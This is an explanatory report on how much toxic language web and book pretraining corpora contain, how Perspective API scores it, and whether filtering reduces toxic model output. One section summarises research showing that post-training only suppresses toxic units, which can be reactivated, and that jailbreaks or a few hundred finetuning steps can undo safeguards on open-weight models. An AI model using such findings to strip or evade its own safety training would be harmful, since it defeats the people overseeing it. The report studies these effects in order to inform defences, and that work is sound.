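# Toxic language in pretraining corpora and whether language models can use context to interpret it

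## What counts as toxic language, and how it is scored in training text

Researchers use "toxic language" loosely to mean insults, threats, slurs and harassment, and often obscene or sexual language too. The term comes from the moderation of online comments. It became important for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they learn to write from web pages and books, which contain plenty of toxic language. Some of it was written to hurt someone. Much of the rest is a villain talking in a novel, a journalist quoting a politician or a historian reprinting old propaganda. Some developers remove toxic text before training, some leave it in, and some keep it but label it. Their disagreement is largely about whether software can tell from context what a writer meant.

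### Learning by predicting the next word

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to random values. Developers run it over a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose the model has reached the last word of "the cat sat on the mat". The training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to "mat" and computes a penalty, −log *p*. The penalty is zero if *p* is 1, about 0.7 if *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process on more text.

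This procedure treats good and bad text the same way. The model learns to predict the words of an insult like any others, and the formula for the penalty is the same whether the author meant the insult or gave it to a character. Only the surrounding words differ. The model has access to those words as it predicts, but researchers still disagree about how much they change what it learns.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in a plausible way. Post-training then shapes how that model behaves. *Word Order's Impacts* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) outlines the recipe behind the early ChatGPT. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI finetuned the model on them, meaning it trained the existing model further on this smaller, chosen set. People then ranked several outputs, a second model learned to turn such rankings into a reward score,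 and further training pushed the language model toward higher scores. A developer can therefore try to reduce toxic output by changing the corpus before pretraining or the model's behavior afterwards.

Toxic text has to be found before anyone can act on it, and pretraining corpora are too large for people to read. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was trained on about 8 million web documents. A person reading one document a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 67 years to finish them, and that corpus is tiny by current standards. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) examined GPT-2's corpus and an open replica of it, at least 80 gigabytes of text in all, and cited this scale as the reason for relying on an automatic scorer.

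### Perspective API

Their scorer was Perspective API, a service that other programs call over the internet. Most published measurements of toxic text in corpora rely on it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 for publishers with comment sections. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, described news sites that had shut down comments because sorting through millions of them took too much money and labor. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign.

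Perspective scores a piece of text from 0 to 1 on each of several attributes, or kinds of language. The main attribute is toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion.

To teach the classifier this idea, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The workers also answered yes-or-no questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or threatening. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) instead reports three to ten raters per comment, and says the label was the fraction who called the comment toxic, so six out of ten gave a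 label of 0.6.

Gehman and colleagues report that the comments came from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The classifier performs very well on comments, with a reported AUC of 0.97. This means that it scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 97% of the time.

Gehman and colleagues scored their corpora on eight attributes:

| Attribute | What it covers |
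|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to drive people from a discussion |
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comments |
| Profanity | Swearing, cursing and other obscene language |
| Insult | Inflammatory or negative comments toward a person or group |
| Threat | An intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on a person or group |
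| Identity attack | Negative or hateful comments that target people for their identity |
| Sexual content | References to sexual acts or body parts, and other lewd material |
| Flirtation | Pickup lines, compliments on someone's looks, subtle innuendo |

A love scene can score high for flirtation or sexual content without being hostile, so a study that counts a text as toxic when any attribute is high will count the scene as toxic. Jigsaw also classed flirtation as one of its experimental attributes, which it had tested less thoroughly, and Rieder and Skop note that it discouraged their use in real settings.

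The narrower scores can be wrong on very dull material. A copy of Gehman and colleagues' data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, includes half a sentence about a change that would end a district court trial and open the way to an appeal. The fragment scored 0.20 for toxicity, 0.46 for flirtation and 0.69 for threat. The phrase "put an end to" may have caused the high threat score, but the scores come with no explanation.

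### What a score of 0.5 means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, which *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) repeats, a comment like "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that eight people in ten would call it toxic. On this reading, a score of 0.5 would mean that half of readers would call the text toxic. The score measures likelihood, not severity, so a mildly rude remark that everybody recognizes as rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

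Gehman and colleagues treat a score as the probability that a text is toxic because Jigsaw calibrated its scores. Jigsaw adjusted the classifier's raw outputs, without changing their order, so that raters had labeled about 80% of the examples scoring 0.8 as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call the scores uncalibrated. They object, among other things, that Jigsaw fitted the scores to a set of examples with an artificial balance of toxic and harmless text. If toxic text is rarer in a web corpus than in that set, fewer than 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 in the corpus will be toxic.

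Survey evidence supports the critics. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with ratings from 17,280 people. Comments with higher scores were generally rated more toxic, but even in the highest score band, no more than half of the comments were typically rated "moderately toxic" or worse. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, though no rater found it toxic. The gap is partly because "moderately toxic" is a stricter test than "toxic at all", but that hardly explains this example. Gehman and colleagues found closer agreement in their own check, in which three of them judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with the scorer 88% of the time. The scores roughly follow human judgment, but it is unsafe to assume that a score of 0.5 means exactly half of readers would find a text toxic.

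Anyone who wants to count or remove toxic texts must also pick a threshold, the score at which they classify a text as toxic. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent text. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) chose 0.531 by comparing scores with human labels on a sample of tweets. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) required that people judge at least three quarters of the flagged comments toxic, and only a threshold of 0.9 on the severe toxicity score met that standard.

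Filtering thresholds vary as much. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a tool for cleaning training data, discards text that scores above 0.5 by default. Jigsaw's guidance, in a copy hosted by the software project ModsysML, recommended 0.9 or 0.95 for this purpose because lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that people online harass certain groups so often that toxicity turns up wherever others discuss those groups, and that a developer who removes too much of it may end up with a model that cannot talk about them. The percentage of a corpus that counts as "toxic" therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen, as well as on the text itself.

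### The end of the service

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and Jigsaw is not offering users direct help in switching to another one. The loss is awkward for researchers because the scores were never stable, as Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time and kept the name. Gehman and colleagues used an earlier model in 2020 than the one described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), a multilingual replacement that reads raw bytes instead of words and has 38 million labeled training records drawn from traffic to the service.

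The changes were large enough to alter published conclusions. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the outputs of all the models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, with a newer version of Perspective, and the ranking of well-known models changed. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring the same prompts also cut the number labeled toxic by 49%. Once the service is gone, nobody will be able to repeat such a check or score a new corpus on the old scale. Later scorers will still be able to compare their results with an archive that Hartmann and colleagues have published, which contains 5.9 million scores for texts from 77 datasets.

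Other scorers are only approximate substitutes for Perspective. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of tweets, Perspective's toxicity scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open alternative, and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. The higher correlation is somewhat inflated because Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, released for public competitions. Toxicity rates from 2020 and 2027 will come from different scorers, so a difference between them may not reflect any difference in the text.

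Hartmann and colleagues also note that some developers used Perspective both to filter a corpus and to grade the resulting model, which complicates any claim that filtering works. If Perspective misclassifies a dialect or a reclaimed slur as abuse, the filter deletes text containing it, and the model then scores better for never producing such language.

### Dialogue, quotation and the author's own view

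Jigsaw's definition assumes a conversation that someone could leave, so it does not fit a novel, whose characters cannot leave the page and whose readers are not taking part in a discussion. Perspective also cannot distinguish fiction from a comment. Rieder and Skop found that it scores each text by itself, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters, fewer than a hundred words of ordinary English. Its score for a page of fiction is therefore a guess at how people would react to the opening lines if someone had posted them as a comment. Quotation causes similar trouble. VentureBeat reported on a study in which Perspective did particularly badly with posts that quoted hate speech in order to denounce it.

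An invented sentence, "Bakers are lazy fools", is enough to show what goes missing. It might appear in any of these forms:

- "Bakers are lazy fools," said Tom, and he slammed the shop door.
- The mayor wrote that "bakers are lazy fools", and the guild demanded an apology.
- Bakers are lazy fools, and this town should stop buying from them.

Philosophers distinguish using words to say something from mentioning them, which means quoting or discussing them. The writer of the last version uses the sentence against bakers, while the reporter who covers the mayor's letter only mentions the sentence. Fiction is a mixed case because Tom uses the words within the story, but the novelist only presents them.

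Endorsement, the author's own agreement with what a passage says, is separate from mention. An author who mentions a statement usually doesn't endorse it, but the reporter could have added "and he was right", and a novelist can arrange a plot so that Tom turns out to speak for the author. Readers work out which it is from the frame, the signs around a passage that show how to take it. The frame includes quotation marks, "said Tom" and the guild's demand for an apology. Parts of it may be far from the passage, such as the words "a novel" on a title page three hundred pages earlier. Without the frame, all three versions are the same four words, so a scorer that receives only those words must give them all the same score.

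Whether context can help distinguish Tom's outburst from the tirade against bakers depends on the stage of a model's development. A filter uses context if it keeps the outburst and discards the tirade. Whether it can do this depends on the classifier and how much of the document it reads.

Training is harder to reason about. A model uses context during training if Tom's insult changes it differently from the same insult in the author's own voice. Next-word prediction somewhat encourages this, because insults are more likely after "the villain sneered" than in a recipe, and a model that learns this difference predicts text more accurately. But the model uses the same parameters for everything else it writes, so what it learns from a villain's insults may also affect its other writing.

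The finished model may also encounter Tom in a text that a user gives it. Using context here means recognizing that a character is speaking and responding accordingly. A model might do this very well even if a crude filter chose its corpus. It might also correctly identify an insult in someone else's text and still produce one itself, since recognizing toxic language and refraining from it are different abilities.

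## How much toxic language web and book corpora contain

Using Perspective with a threshold of 0.5, Gehman and colleagues classified 2% to 4% of the web documents in GPT-2's corpus and its open replica as toxic, and about 9% of sentences from a collection of novels. The two rates are hard to compare because scoring a sentence is very different from scoring a document. Even for web text alone, the rate depends heavily on the detector and the counting rule.

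### Web pages

OpenWebText, the replica of GPT-2's corpus, also consists of about eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to. Its builders kept only links from posts with a popularity score of at least three, and they dropped very short pages. Gehman and colleagues estimate that the two corpora overlap by about 29%. The table gives the share of documents that scored 0.5 or more on each attribute.

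| Attribute | OpenWebText | GPT-2's corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Flirtation | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Threat | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Identity attack | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Insult | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Sexual content | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Profanity | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Toxicity | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Severe toxicity | 1.4% | 4.1% |

The rates in the toxicity row correspond to roughly 170,000 documents in OpenWebText and 340,000 in GPT-2's corpus. GPT-2's corpus has twice the rate even though OpenAI had excluded links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities. The figures in the GPT-2 column are also surprisingly similar, all between 4.1% and 5.0%. Severe toxicity is almost as common as toxicity, although very hateful text ought to be a fairly small part of all rude text. It would be unwise to read much into the differences within that column.

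Flirtation is the most common label in OpenWebText, nearly four times as common as toxicity. Most of the corpus's documents come from news sites, which publish little flirtatious writing. Some of the flagged pages may be celebrity coverage that compliments someone's looks, and others are probably errors by this experimental attribute, but the label doesn't indicate hostility in either case.

In OpenWebText, 2.1% of documents score at least 0.5 on the toxicity attribute. Counting a document as toxic when any of the eight attributes reaches 0.5 would raise that figure to between 7.9% and 31.3%. The lower bound is the share of documents that reach 0.5 for flirtation, the most common label. The upper bound is the sum of the shares for all eight attributes, which would be the total if no document had more than one label.

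Gehman and colleagues also found that at least 212,000 pages in OpenWebText, or 3%, had been shared on Reddit in communities that the site later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). GPT-2's corpus included at least 40,000 pages shared in a quarantined forum for Donald Trump's supporters and 4,000 from a banned white nationalist one. Pages from such communities scored as toxic more often, as did pages from unreliable news sites. But an ordinary newspaper article can be posted in such a forum, so these counts don't measure toxicity and should not be added to the toxicity rate.

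Most later models use training text from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases a new snapshot of the web every month or so. For *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files in a snapshot from late 2020, which left 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They looked for hate speech in three ways. A neural classifier called DELIMIT flagged 5.24% of pages, and an older statistical classifier, HateSonar, flagged 4.02%. In a keyword search, 6.38% of pages had at least three matches from a list of hateful terms.

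The three methods gave similar totals, between 4% and 6%, but often flagged different pages. The term list caught racial slurs. HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, while many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence that any one method found the hate speech.

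The share of pages flagged using the term list also depends on how many matches are required. Pages counted as hateful fall from 17.78% when one match is enough to 1.16% when ten are required. For sexual terms, the share falls from 2.36% to 0.73%.

Luccioni and Viviano then checked whether a common quality filter would remove such content. The filter uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model trained on a respectable source such as Wikipedia predicts a page, so pages that resemble the source get low scores. In the third of pages with the lowest perplexity, 0.08% contained ten or more sexual terms, compared with 1.98% in the highest third. The results for hate speech depended on the detector. DELIMIT flagged 5.77% of pages in the lowest third and 5.66% in the highest, while HateSonar flagged 3.47% and 5.09%. The filter may work better on sexual content because pornographic sites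 are full of keywords and fragments, which look nothing like an encyclopedia, while a racist essay may be grammatical.

None of these rates separates pages that spread hatred from pages that report on it. To try to separate them, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two corpora derived from it, C4 (a cleaned collection from 2019) and FineWeb (a more recent one). A page was "toxic" if it promoted harm and "topical" if it discussed a harmful subject without promoting harm, such as a history of riots or a clinical guide to eating disorders.

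Toxic pages made up 4.1% of the raw Common Crawl sample, 3.9% of FineWeb and 2.1% of C4. The share of topical pages, which discuss harm rather than promote it, ranged from 3.4% to 10.6%. These ranges suggest that discussion of harm is probably more common on the web than promotion of it, and a developer who removed every page on a harmful subject would lose a good deal of journalism and medical advice. C4's low rate may reflect its original cleaning, which discarded any page containing a word on a banned list.

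The toxic rates are close to those for GPT-2's corpus mostly by coincidence, because the definitions of toxicity differ. Mendu and colleagues include health disinformation, fraud guides and encouragement of self-harm, which can all be politely written, while a rude comment about a film might well be labeled safe. The labels are also imperfect. On 491 pages, many of them chosen because they touched on harmful subjects, the same method found 79% of the pages that two experts had labeled toxic.

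Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, object that all such studies rely on small samples. This matters little for an overall rate, because with a million randomly chosen pages the margin of error on a rate of 4% is about 0.04 percentage points, much smaller than the disagreements between detectors. Their objection is stronger for rare material, such as a cluster of extremist sites, which a sample could miss entirely. They built a search index of 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb, covering German, French, Italian and Swiss German. A search takes under two seconds and returns the text around each match, so a researcher can see whether a slur appears in abuse or in a news report about abuse. But a count of matching phrases is not a toxicity rate, so someone still has to read the results.

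### Novels

The 9% figure for fiction comes from BookCorpus, which OpenAI used to train its 2018 model GPT-1. Google trained BERT on BookCorpus and Wikipedia. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT had originally collected the books to match sentences in novels with dialogue in film subtitles. They took free ebooks of more than 20,000 words from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own work.

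The collectors reported 11,038 books in 16 genres. Romance was the largest genre they listed, with 2,865 books, and fantasy had 1,479. Bandy and Vincent (2021) audited the files in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning* and found only 7,185 different books, of which about 2,930 appeared more than once and a few appeared five times. They estimate that about 3,490 people wrote the collection, which was roughly 2% of what Smashwords offered in 2014. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, see it as fairly representative of popular commercial fiction in the early 2010s, but it represents older novels and literary fiction poorly.

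Gehman and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 sentences from BookCorpus and found that 9.1% scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. Sampling error is small, at about 0.2 percentage points, although books with several copies had more chances to contribute sentences. The two examples they print are melodramatic fiction. In the first, which scored 0.98, a man called Carlos bellows insults at someone he refuses to recognize. In the second, which scored 0.84, the narrator compares a look in a man's eyes to a rapist's hunger. Neither insults a real person, but whether a filter can be expected to detect that is a separate question from how often it flags text. Gehman and colleagues suspect that such material explains why GPT-1 produced highly toxic text sooner than its successors when generating text without a prompt.

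A count of banned words gives a much lower figure. Bandy and Vincent searched all 74 million sentences for words on a widely used list of obscenities, and 984,028 sentences, or 1.3%, contained at least one. If both figures are right, at least six in seven of the sentences that Perspective flagged contain no word on the list, so their scores must come from milder insults, violence or the overall meaning of the sentence. Bandy and Vincent also point out that a sentence containing a listed word isn't necessarily abusive. Their sample included hateful slurs and pornographic dialogue, but "oh, shit." alone occurred 250 times.

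The 9.1% for novels can be compared only very loosely with the 2.1% and 4.3% for web documents, because the first is a share of sentences and the others are shares of whole documents. A sentence in BookCorpus has 13 words on average, so if one of them is "bastard", that word dominates the score. The same word in the middle of a thousand-word article has far less influence, and it may have had none if Perspective already had the 501-character limit that Hartmann and colleagues describe. An article with five rude sentences can easily count as one clean document. The average book in the corpus has about 6,700 sentences, so a rate of 9.1% implies around 610 flagged sentences per book, and by that standard almost any novel contains toxic language.

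A fair test would score sentences of similar length from both sources with the same version of Perspective. The 100,000 web sentences in *RealToxicityPrompts* can't serve as the comparison because Gehman and colleagues took equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, so half score above 0.5 by design. The team also released sentence-level scores for all of OpenWebText, which would be a better starting point.

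### From sentences to passages

Filters usually remove passages or whole documents, so a developer needs to know how flagged sentences are spread through a book. Suppose first that they fall at random, so that each sentence has a 9.1% chance of a flag whatever its neighbors contain. A sentence then has a 90.9% chance of passing. For a passage of 20 sentences, about a page of a paperback, the chance that every sentence passes is

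0.909²⁰ ≈ 0.15.

The other 85% of passages contain at least one flagged sentence. Even eight sentences are enough to bring the chance above one half.

In real novels, however, flagged sentences cluster, which leaves more passages clean. Insults come in quarrels and sexual language comes in love scenes, while a description of a harbor may run for pages without either. Suppose that a fifth of passages are heated and have 40% of their sentences flagged, while the rest have about 1.4% flagged. The overall rate is still 9.1%. Nearly all the heated passages contain a flagged sentence, but only 24% of the calm ones do, so the share of passages with at least one drops from 85% to about 39%. In the most extreme case, where flagged sentences fill entire passages and never appear elsewhere, that share would be 9.1%.

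A filter that drops a passage for a single flagged sentence would therefore remove far more than the 9.1% of text that Perspective flagged. If flagged sentences are spread randomly, a discarded passage of twenty sentences contains about two flagged sentences and eighteen unflagged ones. In the clustered example, only about fifteen of the twenty are unflagged, but the filter removes almost every quarrel and love scene and leaves most of the descriptions of setting. The model then trains on novels with much of the conflict missing.

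A filter that gives the whole passage one score may keep it, since nineteen mild sentences can outweigh one insult. The choice between these two designs matters more for longer texts. A rule that removes any book with a flagged sentence would delete nearly the entire collection. Even if the rule flagged only sentences with a word from the list of obscenities, it would probably delete most of the collection, because the average book contains 89 such sentences.

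### Toxic books, high-quality books

Developers have since used much larger collections of fiction. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's investigation in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. That is more than 50,000 books, about eight times the number of different titles in BookCorpus.

The Pile, an open corpus of about 800 gigabytes, combines 22 sources, including several collections of books. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) grouped these sources into domains such as web pages, code, medical papers and books, and compared the average document in each domain with the average for the whole corpus. The book domain contains a newer version of BookCorpus, older works from Project Gutenberg and a large general collection called Books3. It had the highest toxicity of any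 domain and stood out for profanity and sexual content, but its quality scores were second only to Wikipedia's.

The quality score comes from a simple classifier that Google had used for its own models. It was trained to tell Wikipedia and books from other text, so it was almost bound to rate books well. Longpre and colleagues also offer a more substantial explanation, that books tend to contain meaningful, well-edited sentences as well as strong language and erotic subjects. The pattern extends beyond books, since documents with high toxicity generally had higher predicted quality than documents with low toxicity. They were also 3.5 times as long in the Pile and 2.5 times as long in C4. C4 is made of web pages, so books as such can't fully explain the pattern there.

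For both corpora, Longpre and colleagues report how much data remains after filtering at different Perspective thresholds. They used a version of C4 without its usual removal of pages with banned words. Turned around, their figures give the share that each filter removes:

| Filter | Removed from the Pile | Removed from C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, 0.95 | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Perspective, 0.9 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
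| Perspective, 0.7 | 9.2% | 14.2% |
| Perspective, 0.5 | 19.3% | 24.2% |
| Perspective, 0.3 | 39.9% | 39.2% |
| List of banned words | 29.3% | 21.4% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter removes about a fifth of the Pile and a quarter of C4, whereas the same threshold marked only 2% to 4% of GPT-2's corpus and its replica as toxic. The different selection of pages and Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective between the two studies are more likely causes than a more toxic web. Longpre and colleagues built four snapshots of C4 dating from 2013 to 2022 and found that toxicity scores fell slightly in the later ones. If the shares measure the amount of text rather than the number of documents, long toxic documents count for more, which may also contribute to the difference.

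Unlike Perspective at a threshold of 0.5, the list of banned words removes more of the Pile than of C4. This is probably because documents in the Pile are 2.4 times as long on average, and a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. A single listed swearword is enough to exclude a 90,000-word novel.

Quality filters therefore tend to keep novels, which resemble the books the filters were trained on, while toxicity filters tend to remove them because their characters swear, threaten each other and have sex. A developer who wants good prose without toxic language cannot get it by raising the quality threshold alone, and must also decide what to do with toxic novels.

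## The case for removing toxic text before training

The simplest policy is to leave out all toxic text, including novels as well as web pages. Its supporters point out that a base model learns to predict whatever is in its corpus, so one trained on a lot of abuse learns to write it. Developers can later train the model to be polite, but that may only hide what it learned. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. People can often recover it with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training) or a little more finetuning. If the model was never trained on toxic text, there should be much less to recover.

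### What post-training leaves in place

The most direct evidence that post-training hides toxic language comes from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a model small enough to analyze in detail. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 units that, when active, make some words more likely and others less likely. To find the units that matter for toxicity, the team first trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal activity, with 94% accuracy. They then searched for the units whose effect most resembled what the classifier had learned to detect. One of these units made swearwords and "garbage" more likely, and another did the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

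On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw extremely toxic text, the model's continuations had an average toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting the swearing unit's contribution lowered the score to 0.305, so the unit did contribute to toxic output.

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimization, a standard post-training method. It uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one harmless and one toxic, and adjusts the model to make the harmless one more likely and the toxic one less likely. After about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score had fallen to 0.208, but the model's parameters had barely changed and the toxic units were intact. Tiny changes across many layers had shifted the model's internal activity so that those units became active less often. The team could also bring toxicity back to its old level without retraining the model.

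This is strong evidence about one training method on one small model, but it may not hold for every method. Preference training of this kind deliberately keeps a model close to its starting point, and Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why the changes were so small and widely spread. Ordinary finetuning has no such constraint, but a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues found that finetuning on artificial tasks usually left a model's abilities in place and added a thin "wrapper" over them.

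Removing toxic text before training matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and finetune, than for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, since the company can stop users from altering it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of finetuning or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards on open-weight models. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus without documents related to biological threats, and these models withstood up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on that subject.

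That result is often the best argument for filtering, but it concerns knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say that the lasting benefit does not seem to extend to toxicity. This makes sense, since a model cannot easily work out a laboratory technique it never read about, but it needs only a few common words and a rude tone to write an insult. Filtering may still make a model less likely to write insults, but it probably can't remove the ability.

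### How the filters work

Developers usually filter out toxic text after removing badly written pages and duplicates, according to *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues. The method that takes the least computation is to list web addresses or other sources to avoid and have a program drop every page from them, without examining the text. For GPT-2, OpenAI listed Reddit communities whose links it would not follow. Blocking a source also removes its harmless pages, and abuse from other sources still gets through. A page linked from both a blocked community and an allowed one could presumably still enter the corpus.

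A word-list filter compares each word on a page with a list and discards the page if it finds a match. Google cleaned the C4 corpus this way, using a list of insults, vulgar terms and slurs. The method is fast and easy to inspect, but it keeps racist essays written in polite vocabulary and discards scholarly articles that quote a slur.

A developer can also score every document with a classifier such as Perspective and discard those that score above a chosen threshold. This can catch politely worded hate and spare some harmless swearing, but the classifier's mistakes become the filter's mistakes, and scoring trillions of words takes a lot of computing.

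Developers can remove less harmless text by combining a word list with a classifier, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents in the corpus with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, passed without further review. In the last phase of training, a small classifier reviewed the rest. The word list alone would have removed 9.4% of the documents in that phase, but the classifier restored nearly half of these, reducing the share removed to 5.0%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. A developer could build a similar pipeline for slurs, with the classifier checking whether a page that contains one is a novel or a rant.

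It is hard to find out how developers filter their training data. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In their survey, Wang and colleagues complain that developers of many prominent models either disclose nothing about how they built their corpora or list their techniques without explaining why they chose them.

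Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is a recent example of uneven disclosure. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report traces the English web text through each stage of cleaning, from 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion, but covers safety filtering in one paragraph. Automated filters removed sensitive personal information and "not safe for work" content, a label that usually means sexual material. The paragraph gives no threshold for sexual content, so readers can't tell whether a novel with one explicit chapter would have been kept. It also doesn't say how much sexual content was removed or mention insults or hate speech.

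Reflection AI included well-written documents on taboo subjects in the test set for its quality classifier, to check that the classifier was not marking pages down for their topic. But a page that passes the quality classifier can still fail the safety filter. Reflection AI also says that its future filters will target individual harms, which suggests that the present ones are fairly broad.

### Novels, web text and toxic output

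If models reproduce their training data, a model trained on more toxic text should generate more of it. Gehman and colleagues tested this by having five models generate 10,000 short texts each without a prompt, then estimating the highest toxicity score in a batch. Every model produced a text scoring above 0.5 within 100 texts. GPT-1, which was trained on the novels in BookCorpus, reached high scores in fewer texts than GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were trained largely on web pages.

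The lowest toxicity scores came from CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, when it was given the control token that makes it write in the style of Wikipedia. Gehman and colleagues describe this version as trained on just Wikipedia, but it is the same model that they also tested on web text. CTRL was trained on many sources, each with its own control token. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a model trained only on an encyclopedia would behave.

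The gap between GPT-1 and the other models was smaller when they had a prompt to continue. With 25 attempts at each harmless prompt, GPT-1 produced at least one toxic continuation 60% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-2, 50% for GPT-3 and 44% for CTRL in its Wikipedia style. The toxic novels in GPT-1's training data could explain this ranking, but they may not account for the whole gap between GPT-1 and GPT-2, which also differ in how much text they were trained on and how they split it into tokens.

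A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from a single model. Gehman and colleagues continued training one copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, and another copy on the most toxic 2%. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 outputs scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
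|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| After the least toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| After the most toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

These figures imply that about 1.6% of the original model's unprompted outputs were toxic, and that training on the clean documents lowered the rate to about 0.4% while training on the toxic ones raised it to about 10%. The clean version remained about as good as the original at predicting ordinary web text, with a perplexity of 18.6 compared with 18.0.

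But the clean version had already been trained on GPT-2's full corpus, including the toxic pages, and it still wrote something toxic for 59% of toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized toxic text, or that such text affects the model especially strongly in training and is harder to unlearn. Either would be a reason to remove it before training. A simpler possibility is that a model that continues text plausibly will tend to continue a rude opening rudely, whatever it has memorized. Distinguishing between these explanations requires training a model from scratch on filtered text.

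### Filtering the whole corpus

A team at DeepMind did this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, removing every document whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These are very strict thresholds. On Jigsaw's reading of the scores, a document at 0.05 is one that 95% of people would not call toxic. The team chose them for a corpus that Google's word list had already cleaned, in which only 0.6% of documents scored 0.5 or more. (The much higher share that Longpre and colleagues later removed came from a version of C4 without that cleaning.)

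As before, the last three columns give the chance of at least one toxic output in 25.

| Threshold | Documents kept | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

When Gehman and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on filtered data, removing 15% of the documents greatly reduced toxic output, and stricter filtering mostly reduced it further. Yet the model trained without any document scoring above 0.05 for toxicity still produced toxic text for 41% of toxic prompts. It can hardly have learned much abuse from its training data, so some of the remaining toxicity probably came from continuing in the tone of the prompt.

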